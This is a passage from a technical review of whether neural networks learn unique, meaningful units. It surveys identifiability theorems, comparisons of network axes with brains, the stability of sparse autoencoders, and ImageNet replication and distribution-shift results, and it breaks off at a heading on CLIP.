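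The researchers trained more than 12,000 models to test six existing methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each variant adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They ran every method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven sets of artificial images whose true factors were known, and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Because of this, a model with a poorly chosen penalty strength often outscored one with a well-chosen strength.

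Someone without the true factors would also struggle to pick out the lucky runs. Measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, helped little. Settings that had scored best on one data set and measure did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials when both the data set and the measure changed. These figures don't follow from the theorem, since a method with a suitable bias could have succeeded on the same images, but they are what we would expect if the images don't determine which representation is learned and the result depends on chance.

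### Labels and linear maps

Labels add information that pictures alone lack. Roeder and colleagues studied models that give each label y the score g(y)ᵀf(x), where f(x) is the representation and g(y) the label's output vector, and then apply softmax. Most image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which the label is the next token. Suppose two such models have representations of M numbers each and agree on the probability of every label for every input. Their representations must then be linear transformations of each other:

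1. For two labels A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(A) − g(B))ᵀf(x), because the denominator of softmax cancels.
2. The second model gives the same probabilities, so (g(A) − g(B))ᵀf(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))ᵀf′(x).
3. Take M such pairs of labels and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input x.
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

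The last step needs enough labels with sufficiently varied output vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. A representation of M numbers requires at least M + 1 labels. The leopard-and-sofa network fails the condition because it has two units and only two labels. Its probabilities depend only on h₁ − h₂, so (5, 1) and (9, 5) give the same probabilities, and h₁ + h₂ could encode anything without affecting them. A third label, such as "lamp", would meet the condition if its output vector did not lie on the line through the other two.

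GPT-2's labels are its roughly 50,000 tokens, far more than the few thousand numbers, at most, in its representation. A ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 numbers in its last representation but usually only 1,000 ImageNet labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Roeder and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to an exact linear relationship. In a small simulation with 18 classes, the representations of two networks were almost perfectly linearly related. Among four published sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly similar to each other than the earlier layers tested. That fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, although the four models differ in width and don't give identical outputs.

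A linear relationship between two networks doesn't show that either has found the variables behind the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that an ordinary classifier does find them, up to a linear map, if the data arise in the following way:

1. Each class has a central point on a sphere, and there are enough of these points, well spread out.
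2. The hidden variables of an example form a point z on the same sphere. It is drawn from a bell-shaped cloud around the central point v of its class, with a density proportional to exp(κvᵀz), where κ sets how tight the cloud is.
3. Some function turns z into the image, and no two points give the same image.

The classifier must also reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. It then outputs the true probability of each class. If the classes are equally common, the log of the probability ratio between classes A and B is κ(v_A − v_B)ᵀz, which is linear in the hidden variables. The same algebra as before shows that the representation must also be linear in them.

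So the result depends heavily on the second assumption. We could describe the same images with hidden variables that are a curved function of z, and the classifier would then recover these only up to a curved map. Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows the need for an assumption that picks out one description of the data. Here that assumption is the shape of the clouds, together with labels that reveal the classes.

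In simulations with five hidden variables and 100 classes, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 variables, and to 65.5% with five variables and very tight clouds, even though both cases satisfy the assumptions. When the researchers broke the second assumption by changing the shape of the clouds, the figure was 99.6% for one shape and 85.4% for another. They also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, where linear readouts predicted most of the properties that people had annotated in the images, such as unusual shape or texture, better than chance. This is weaker evidence, since those annotations are probably not the variables that generated the photographs, and a readout could predict some of them, such as brightness, from the raw pixels or an untrained network.

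### Nearly equal outputs

Two trained networks never give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This common measure is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ.

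Two models can have almost the same outputs but very different representations. Suppose the first model has a two-dimensional representation, with the output vectors of many labels arranged around a circle, all of length ρ. The representation of each image points most nearly towards the vector of its own label. The second model has the same labels shuffled around the circle, and each cluster of images moves with its label. If ρ is large, both models put nearly all the probability on the correct label, so their outputs are almost the same. But the clusters have different neighbours, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In one example, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations after the best linear matching stayed at about 0.001 or less.

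The proof for exactly equal outputs used ratios of probabilities, including ratios between very unlikely labels. If a network assigns 99.99% probability to "leopard", lowering the probability of "sofa" from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the KL divergence, but it changes the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities by almost 7. Cross-entropy loss is also insensitive to such changes, so two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations.

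Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations after linear matching was only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly equal (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so they illustrate the mechanism but not the theorem itself. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

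Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a stricter distance between outputs, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so is sensitive to differences on unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. The bound is uninformative once 2Mε reaches 1. For a representation with 768 dimensions, that happens at a distance of about 0.00065, and even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be useful. In simulations, wider networks had outputs that were closer by the new distance and representations that were more alike.

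### Agreement between single units

All these positive results concern the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of earlier layers an open problem. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, address those layers, down to single units. They want to explain why networks trained separately, and even brains, develop similar responses, such as the Gabor filters in early vision. "Contravariance" is the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more any two of them must resemble each other.

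Two networks can be weakly or strongly aligned at a layer, and both kinds of alignment are measured on the sums that enter the nonlinearity. In weak alignment, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's sums into the other's for every input of the task. In strong alignment, each unit's sum in one network is a multiple of a single unit's sum in the other, plus a constant.

Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers produces strong alignment at the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero within the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output some weight. ReLU bends where the sum crosses zero, which puts a kink in the next layer's values. An affine map can neither remove the kink nor shift it to other inputs. The second network must therefore have a unit whose sum crosses zero at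 the same inputs, which makes the two sums multiples of each other. If one network has a used unit for spots, the second can't replace it with units that mix spots and edges, because their kinks would be at the wrong inputs.

The number of guaranteed matches depends on how hard the task is. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by the fewest used units a network of the given architecture needs to bring the loss down to a chosen level. If a task needs 60 used units in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the units must match.

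The second theorem removes the need to assume weak alignment at every layer. Agreement at the end of the network spreads backwards, one layer at a time, which the authors compare to closing a zip. It has four conditions:

1. The units use ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.
2. The two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer of the comparison.
3. Every earlier layer is minimal, which means roughly that it has no redundant units and that one can tell apart the functions its units compute.
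4. The weights avoid an exceptional set that has measure zero, so that weights chosen at random would miss it with probability one.

If two networks have exactly equal outputs and satisfy the diversity condition, the second condition follows from Roeder and colleagues' theorem. Nielsen and colleagues' construction shows that it can fail when the outputs are only similar. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of their result for approximate alignment, but its error bound is multiplied by a constant at every layer, and they haven't calculated these constants for real networks. If each were 2, the squared error could grow about a millionfold over ten layers, and the bound would be useful only if the final layers matched extremely well.

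Nobody has established the third condition for large networks either. Yamins and Nayebi think that real networks use a moderate or high share of their units, because larger models keep improving, but they say measuring that share would require pruning or retraining with narrower layers. The fourth condition is not guaranteed, because training does not choose weights at random. They see no immediate reason why training should favour the exceptional set, but leave the question to future work. They credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with key ideas for the second theorem and say they verified all the final proofs themselves.

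The result about single units does not extend to a transformer's residual stream, which has no pointwise nonlinearity to fix its axes. Weak alignment can still spread backwards through the stream. Inside the blocks, strong alignment is possible between units that have a pointwise nonlinearity. It is also possible between attention heads, which move information between tokens, up to changes of coordinates within each head. Yamins and Nayebi use this difference to explain why an earlier comparison of vision transformers found no matching axes, since it compared coordinates of the stream. Adam produces unusual coordinates there, but this does not contradict the missing axis alignment, because those coordinates come from the optimiser and not from the demands of the task.

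### Uniqueness and meaning

The theorems on classifiers determine a representation only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map, which the 2015 canonicality test was supposed to rule out. They guarantee that if a linear readout can find spots in one network, one can find them in the other, but they give no reason to expect a unit for spots in either. So for the last layer, the commenter who proposed the test was right that good performance can't justify interpreting single units. Contravariance theory would justify this for layers with pointwise nonlinearities, but only in networks that meet its conditions.

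Even under those conditions, matching units may not be meaningful, because the conditions don't require each unit to respond to only one feature. If a layer stores more features than it has units, the best solution may need units that each respond to several unrelated features, and two minimal networks would then share the same mixtures. A quantity can also be meaningful without being unique. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ by an affine map, but both measure temperature.

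Networks that agree can also share a mistake. If their training data included no leopard-print sofas, they might all learn the same unit for spots, use it to recognise animals, and misclassify such a sofa. Roeder and colleagues raise a social version of this worry about their own theorem. An identifiable model may learn a biased representation that is fixed for a particular data set and task, and people may then mistake the bias for an impartial statistical pattern.

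## Experiments that rotate the features or search for better ones

The theorems about matching units have conditions that nobody has checked in large networks, but anyone can rotate a layer of a trained network and see what gets worse. A linear readout that is allowed to adapt can undo any rotation, so experimenters mostly choose readouts that use one axis at a time, such as a person looking at pictures, a list of labelled concepts, or a single unit in another network or a brain. If these readouts do better with the native basis than with random bases, the attention people give to single units is partly justified.

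### Counting concept detectors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), the paper that also introduced adversarial examples. They collected the images that most activated single units in a classifier of handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, and looked for what the images had in common. They then did the same for random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all the units. One AlexNet unit favoured white flowers, while one random direction favoured white dogs and another favoured dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units, which is close to what the proposer of the canonicality test argued in 2015.

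However, they judged the pictures by eye, and people can find a theme in almost any handful of pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a count in *Network Dissection*. They assembled about 60,000 images in which people had outlined regions showing some 1,200 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. In the kind of network they studied, a unit gives a value for every part of an image, so they could mark the regions where that value was in the unit's top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its regions and the outlined ones was more than 4% of the total area the two covered, which is a lenient standard.

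Bau and colleagues then applied random rotations to a late layer of an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes. The rotated layer carried the same information but had about 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. The native basis was therefore much better than a random one for finding units that match named concepts. The count depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that responds reliably to something not on the list isn't counted.

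Part of the reason is the nonlinearity, which acts along the unit axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by training small autoencoders with nonlinearities that act along other directions. In one network, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions. He swept a narrow cone around the space of activations and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the new directions and not around the unit axes, while an untrained network showed no such clustering. Bird chose an optimiser and other settings that favour no axes, so the nonlinearity was the only plausible cause. Clustering around an axis doesn't make the axis meaningful, though he also reports units that respond to particular classes of image.

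### Retraining after a rotation

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ran an experiment close to a version of the 2015 canonicality test in which the readout can adapt. They trained a small image classifier to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated the first layer's sums before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, the third and so on.

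Retraining could not undo the rotations. Rotating the sums raised the error significantly, and rotating them in deeper layers raised it more. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in a comparison network whose early layers kept their random initial weights.

This network passes the test, but this is weak evidence about whether its units are meaningful. Rotating the features before the nonlinearity can destroy information that retraining later layers cannot recover. Brown and colleagues showed that a trained layer needs the right orientation relative to its nonlinearity, which could be true even if each unit responds to a mix of unrelated features.

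It seems that many bases give good performance and that training picks one of them partly by chance. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and reordered the units of one to match the other as well as possible. The resulting correlation was well below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

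The early layers have a large influence on which basis a network learns. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, the later units of the two networks matched much better. This held for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They suggest the procedure as a way to give separately trained networks the same basis that takes little compute. But because the agreement comes from copying, it can't be evidence that the shared units are the natural ones.

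### Axes in sight, hearing and the brain

Brown and colleagues asked whether two networks have the same units. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked the weaker question of whether units in networks and brains resemble each other more than random axes would. The preprint appeared in 2024 and the full paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

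Neuroscientists usually compare a network with a brain in ways that ignore the axes. One method checks whether pairs of images that are far apart in the network are also far apart in the brain, which ignores the axes because rotation preserves distances. Another predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, where new weights can undo any rotation. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* shows that, for brain responses to faces and scenes, the usual weighted sums scored about as well whether or not the network's axes lined up with the brain's. It proposes allowing only a few weights, all positive, so that the fit can't compensate for misaligned axes.

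Khosla and colleagues went further and matched individual axes. For each unit or recording site in one system, they found the most similar one in the other and measured how well the pair agreed on new stimuli. They then rotated one system's axes and repeated the matching. The native basis matched better than a rotated one between people, between image or sound networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense.

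Comparing networks with brains is important because units shared by two networks might reflect a habit of engineers, such as using ReLU, whereas a brain isn't built by those engineers or trained with their optimiser. A sceptic could reply that the human visual cortex has regions selective for faces, places and food because these matter to human survival. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* objects that this doesn't explain why networks also develop class-selective units without being told that faces are important.

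Khosla and colleagues also found that, compared with rotated axes, the shared axes needed fewer active neurons for each stimulus and less wiring to the next stage, and improved generalisation under constraints like those of real brains. These advantages would give brains and networks a common reason to prefer certain axes, but they exist only because activity and connections use up resources.

The agreement varies across the brain. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) broke the responses of the higher visual cortex into a few components for each of its three main pathways. Networks trained on a single task can predict all three pathways surprisingly well with the usual methods. But on a measure sensitive to axes, the networks matched the ventral pathway, which is important for recognising objects, much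 better than the other two.

Much of a vision network may have no counterpart even in a brain area that recognises objects. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University reversed the usual test by using recorded neurons to predict the networks' units. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that they recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques while the animals looked at 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. Each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, so the small number of recording sites is probably not the whole explanation. Larger networks did worse on the reverse test, as did networks optimised for a single task. The units that the neurons could predict were also better predictors of human and monkey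 behaviour. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, Kar says the models seem to solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use.

The two lines of work are compatible. Khosla and colleagues showed that the axes a network shares with a brain match better than rotated axes, and Muzellec and Kar showed that a network also contains much that the brain lacks.

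### Twelve language models

Language models are a harder case because the residual stream has no pointwise nonlinearity to favour its coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the matching procedure to the residual streams of 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three were versions of Mamba, which processes text without the attention mechanism of a transformer. To compare two models, they did the following:

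1. They gave both models the same 627 sentences and averaged each unit's values over the words of a sentence. This gives every unit a profile of 627 numbers.
2. For each unit in the target model, they found the source unit with the most strongly correlated profile, positive or negative, on 60% of the sentences.
3. They measured the correlation of each matched pair on a separate 20% of the sentences and averaged it over all target units.
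4. They rotated the source model's axes and repeated steps 2 and 3.

They compared three bases: the native basis, a random rotation of it (averaged over ten draws), and a rotation trained to maximize the matching score. They used the remaining 20% of the sentences to decide when to stop training. The axes of the native basis would be arbitrary if it scored no better than a random one, and fully canonical if it scored as well as the trained rotation. They call anything in between "partially canonical."

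Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation fell in all 12 comparisons, and it fell steadily as the rotation increased, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in a unit's responses, and 0.25 to about 6%. A random direction provides most of the information that a single unit provides about a unit in another model. Two copies of the same model trained from different seeds had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as for other pairs.

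The comparison with brains used voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, in the language areas of people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. A random rotation reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in a second, and all 12 models lost some alignment in both. Scanner data are noisy, which lowers all these scores. De Varda and colleagues selected the most reliable voxels, but even in these, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 or 0.13. In a wider analysis with all the language voxels, the native basis scored about a third of the way from the random score to the best one. Its advantage in the second experiment became marginal when they required matched pairs to correlate positively, which they attribute to an oddity in the largest GPT-2 model.

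They then replaced the target system with properties that linguists and psychologists had labelled. These included correct endings on invented words, whether a sentence is grammatical, category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems"), and ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense or an emotion. The native basis beat the random one by an average of 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the property, and did so in 9 to 12 of the 12 models.

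The trained rotation did far better on these properties, with correlations between about 0.59 and 0.78, so anyone who looks only at single units will miss most of what a linear readout can find. A single rotation trained on all 16 tasks together scored almost as high as separate ones. This isn't very surprising, because rotating an axis until it fits a label amounts to training a linear classifier for that label, and each model has hundreds of axes for the tasks' 23 labels and ratings. A high score for the trained rotation mostly shows that the models encode these properties as directions, but doesn't show that they use that set of axes.

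De Varda and colleagues distinguish the claim that an axis recurs in other models and brains from the claim that it corresponds to something people can interpret. The two are often confused. Matching one model against another tests only for recurrence, since two models could share an axis that no one can interpret. Comparing axes with a list of linguistic properties tests for interpretable content, but only for the properties on the list.

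A unit can also outscore a random direction while responding to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has 100 units and encodes 100 independent features of equal strength. A unit that responds equally to brackets and to French has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. A random axis mixes all 100 features, and the best of 100 random axes would typically reach only about 0.3 with a given feature. The mixed unit's correlation is more than twice as high, but a person who named it the "bracket unit" would be wrong half the time.

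Such axes might help a model by letting later computations read only a few units. De Varda and colleagues trained linear readouts for the linguistic properties and measured how unevenly the weights were spread. In every model, the native basis concentrated the weight on fewer units than random rotations did. They suggest that this concentration could stop different kinds of information from interfering with each other, but they didn't test that.

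The advantage of the native basis grows with training. For five sizes of the Pythia model, the paper compared pairs trained from different seeds at 29 points in training. Before training, the native basis scored only 0.003 higher than a random one, which could be due to chance. By the end the difference was 0.014, and most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. So training creates most of the preference, and Adam is again a possible cause. The paper also suggests that a coordinate of the residual stream may inherit its behaviour from a few units inside the blocks, where a pointwise nonlinearity does fix the axes.

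These measurements also help explain why Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks match better than trained ones. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the matching scores rose early in training, fell and then partly recovered for the native, random and trained rotations alike. The difference between the native and random scores grew slowly throughout. Raw agreement between units can therefore fall even while the axes become more special. To learn about the axes, we need a comparison with a rotated copy, which Brown and colleagues did not make for their pairs of networks.

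De Varda and colleagues report that the native basis is much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory cortex than in language models. They wonder whether this is because the same activations in a language model have to represent grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once. But the vision networks also differed in architecture, with nonlinearities applied directly to the units, so language may not be the cause.

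### More features than units

If a layer represents more features than it has units, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store such features in overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the layer's values are (1, 0). A readout that takes the dot product of these values with each direction gets 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three feature values exactly.

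When the first two features are present together, the values are (0.5, 0.87), and the readout is 0.5 for each, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks began to store more features than they had units once the features were rare enough.

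A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to reverse this. It is a second network, trained on the values h of a layer. It first computes a list of coefficients, f = max(0, Wh + b), which usually has many times more entries than h. It then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt values plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, so that only a few coefficients are above zero for any input. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. In the example with three features, a list of three coefficients could give each feature its own entry.

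This approach doesn't depend on the native basis, because rotating h and the learned directions together leaves the error and the penalty unchanged. Researchers hoped that sparsity would single out directions in place of the unit axes, and that these directions would be the network's true units. In the terms of the 2015 dispute, the autoencoder would break the symmetry, and the way features occur in the data would justify breaking it.

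### Do sparse autoencoders settle on one set of units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define a set of units as canonical if it is unique and complete and its members can't be broken into smaller parts. They trained autoencoders of very different sizes on the same language model and moved directions from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of these directions could replace existing ones that served the same function. Others improved the reconstruction when added, which showed that the smaller autoencoder's set of directions was incomplete.

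Making the dictionary larger did not solve the problem. A further sparse autoencoder, trained on the learned directions themselves, broke many of them into parts. For example, a direction for "Einstein" was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The penalty encourages such compounds. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "triangle" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image shows a blue triangle. An autoencoder with one direction for each uses two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2. If it also has a "blue triangle" direction, it can use a single coefficient of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to the same value. A large dictionary can therefore lower its penalty by including combinations that are common in the data, whether or not the network treats them as units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the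 purpose.

Although researchers choose a dictionary's size, the random seed should not affect which directions it contains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the directions recurred in a second run. Other layers, models and data sets also showed substantial disagreement. Older autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

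Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) disagree with the pessimistic reading. They argue in a position paper that researchers should aim for agreement between runs and report it routinely. They measure agreement by matching the directions of two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders scored 0.80 on a language model's activations. This score is hard to compare with the 30%, because an average can be high while a sizeable minority of directions have no good match. But it shows that instability depends on how researchers train the autoencoder, so the low figures aren't a fixed property of the language model.

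Another reply is to restrict the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) did this for vision models by requiring every learned direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. An ordinary autoencoder may place its directions anywhere that lowers the error. The restriction made the dictionaries much more stable from run to run. However, any strong enough restriction makes runs agree, even an arbitrary one such as fixing the directions in advance. As Locatello and colleagues argued about disentanglement, a bias towards one solution is useful only if it suits the data. Canonical units require agreement between runs, but we need a separate argument that the network uses them.

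### Back to single neurons

Some researchers have returned to studying the units inside the blocks of language models. De Varda and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Aryaman Arora and colleagues that circuits traced through these units are as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. If so, a short description of what the model does does not require the autoencoder's extra directions. Nick Cammarata argued the same year that networks are "already clean" and that researchers should study neurons directly.

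Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, also start from these units but treat each one as a mixture. An active unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the unit promotes the tokens with the highest scores. Avrahamy and colleagues noticed that units already known to promote a single concept have unusually high kurtosis in these scores, with a few tokens far above the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the median unit of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen units from the same layers.

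Their method, ROTATE, searches for such directions near a given unit. It rotates the unit's weight vector to increase the kurtosis of the token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original vector. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. Each result is a "vocabulary channel", meant to capture one of the concepts that the unit mixes. The method needs only the model's weights, with no text to run through it. It also doesn't need the stream's own coordinates, because it uses the vocabulary as its axes.

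Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random units from each of two layers in a Llama model and a Gemma model. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 examples that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if its unit responded significantly more to the fitting examples. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% of features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, which were trained to describe the residual stream and not the weights of single units. Avrahamy and colleagues also report that different random starts lead to the same channels, the stability that Paulo and Belrose found lacking. But a search for sharp peaks in the vocabulary will find only features that concern particular tokens, and it worked best in the middle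 and later layers, where the stream is closest to the output.

So a typical unit contains several concepts, even in layers where the native basis is privileged. It is again doubtful whether the parts are the true units, because a different measure of "sharp" might divide the unit differently.

Some features may not correspond to a single axis. Researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which de Varda and colleagues mention as an example of structure that single directions can't capture. Describing a circle takes two axes, but any two perpendicular axes in its plane work equally well. A search for canonical units could at best identify the plane, and the choice of axes within it would still be arbitrary, as the 2015 commenter feared.

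## Measurements of transfer to new datasets and domains

The first two tests on the 2015 list keep the features fixed and change the inputs, unlike the canonicality test, which changes the features. Researchers have run many experiments with changed inputs, mostly to find out how useful a network is outside its training data. It is less clear what we can conclude about naturalness from the results.

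### Classes, readouts and baselines

The 2015 list never defined a domain, so researchers who work with images usually call an experiment a dataset test if it keeps the original classes and a transfer test if it uses new ones. Some cases remain unclear, such as sketches of the ImageNet classes, which keep the original labels although few people would say that a pencil drawing and a photograph belong to the same domain.

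Experiments that need a new readout usually train a linear classifier on frozen features. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes a general-purpose vision network from Meta, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a linear model on its output. The paper uses a linear model for simplicity and notes that the classes may not be linearly separable. A low score could therefore mean either that the information is missing from the features or only that a linear readout can't use it.

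A nearest-neighbour readout gives a new image the most common label among, say, the 20 labelled images with the closest representations. It has no weights to train, so it is sensitive to changes in the representation that a linear classifier could undo. Suppose images of two leopards have the representations (5, 1) and (2, 1), and an image of a sofa has (5, 3). The first leopard is at distance 3 from the other leopard but only 2 from the sofa. If we double the second unit's values, the distance to the sofa becomes 4, and the other leopard, still 3 away, becomes the nearest neighbour.

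Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the new data. It usually gives the highest score, but it also changes the representation.

Each score also needs a baseline, such as a classifier that works on raw pixels, the same network trained from scratch on the new data, or other networks that were equally accurate on the old data.

### ImageNet rebuilt

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran what should have been a very mild test of transfer to a new dataset. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test images by searching Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period, asking crowdworkers which ones showed the class in question, and keeping ten for each of the 1,000 classes. They did not retrain the networks' readouts.

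Every network did worse on the new images, which became known as ImageNet-V2. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only a point or two. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks on the same test images. In that case, later networks should have lost more accuracy, since their designers had had more time to tune them. The opposite happened. The accuracies lay close to the line

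new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, they recovered the old accuracies almost exactly.

Recht and colleagues (2019) had tried to make their new ImageNet test images as hard as the originals by matching the share of crowdworkers who selected each image for its class. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained how this could fail. With only about ten crowdworkers per image, the measured share is noisy, and the Flickr pool contained many unclear images, some of which were included because they scored well by chance. The paper compares this to a fair coin that lands heads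 ten times in a row and so looks like a coin with two heads.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the shares with 40 workers per image and found averages of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. So most of the drop reflects harder photographs, and ordinary ImageNet networks come fairly close to passing this version of the dataset test. However, the new images share tendencies with the old ones, such as showing what people like to photograph and upload to Flickr, so passing the test is only weak evidence of naturalness.

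### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models' accuracy on held-out data from their training source with their accuracy on shifted data, and found that the relationship often followed a straight line. After a transformation that stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, the line's R² (1 for a perfect fit) was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite images taken years after the training images.

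On several datasets, nearest neighbours, kernel machines and other older methods lay on the same line as deep networks. A nearest-neighbour method learns no representation, yet it has the accuracy on the new data that its accuracy on the old data would predict for a deep network. This is a problem for using dataset tests to detect natural representations. Deep networks are more accurate on both the old and new data, but their position on the line gives no further information about their features.

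This pattern does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues also studied slides of breast cancer tissue from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the training data are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, models that do better on the old data can even do worse on the new data.

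### The exception made by CLIP

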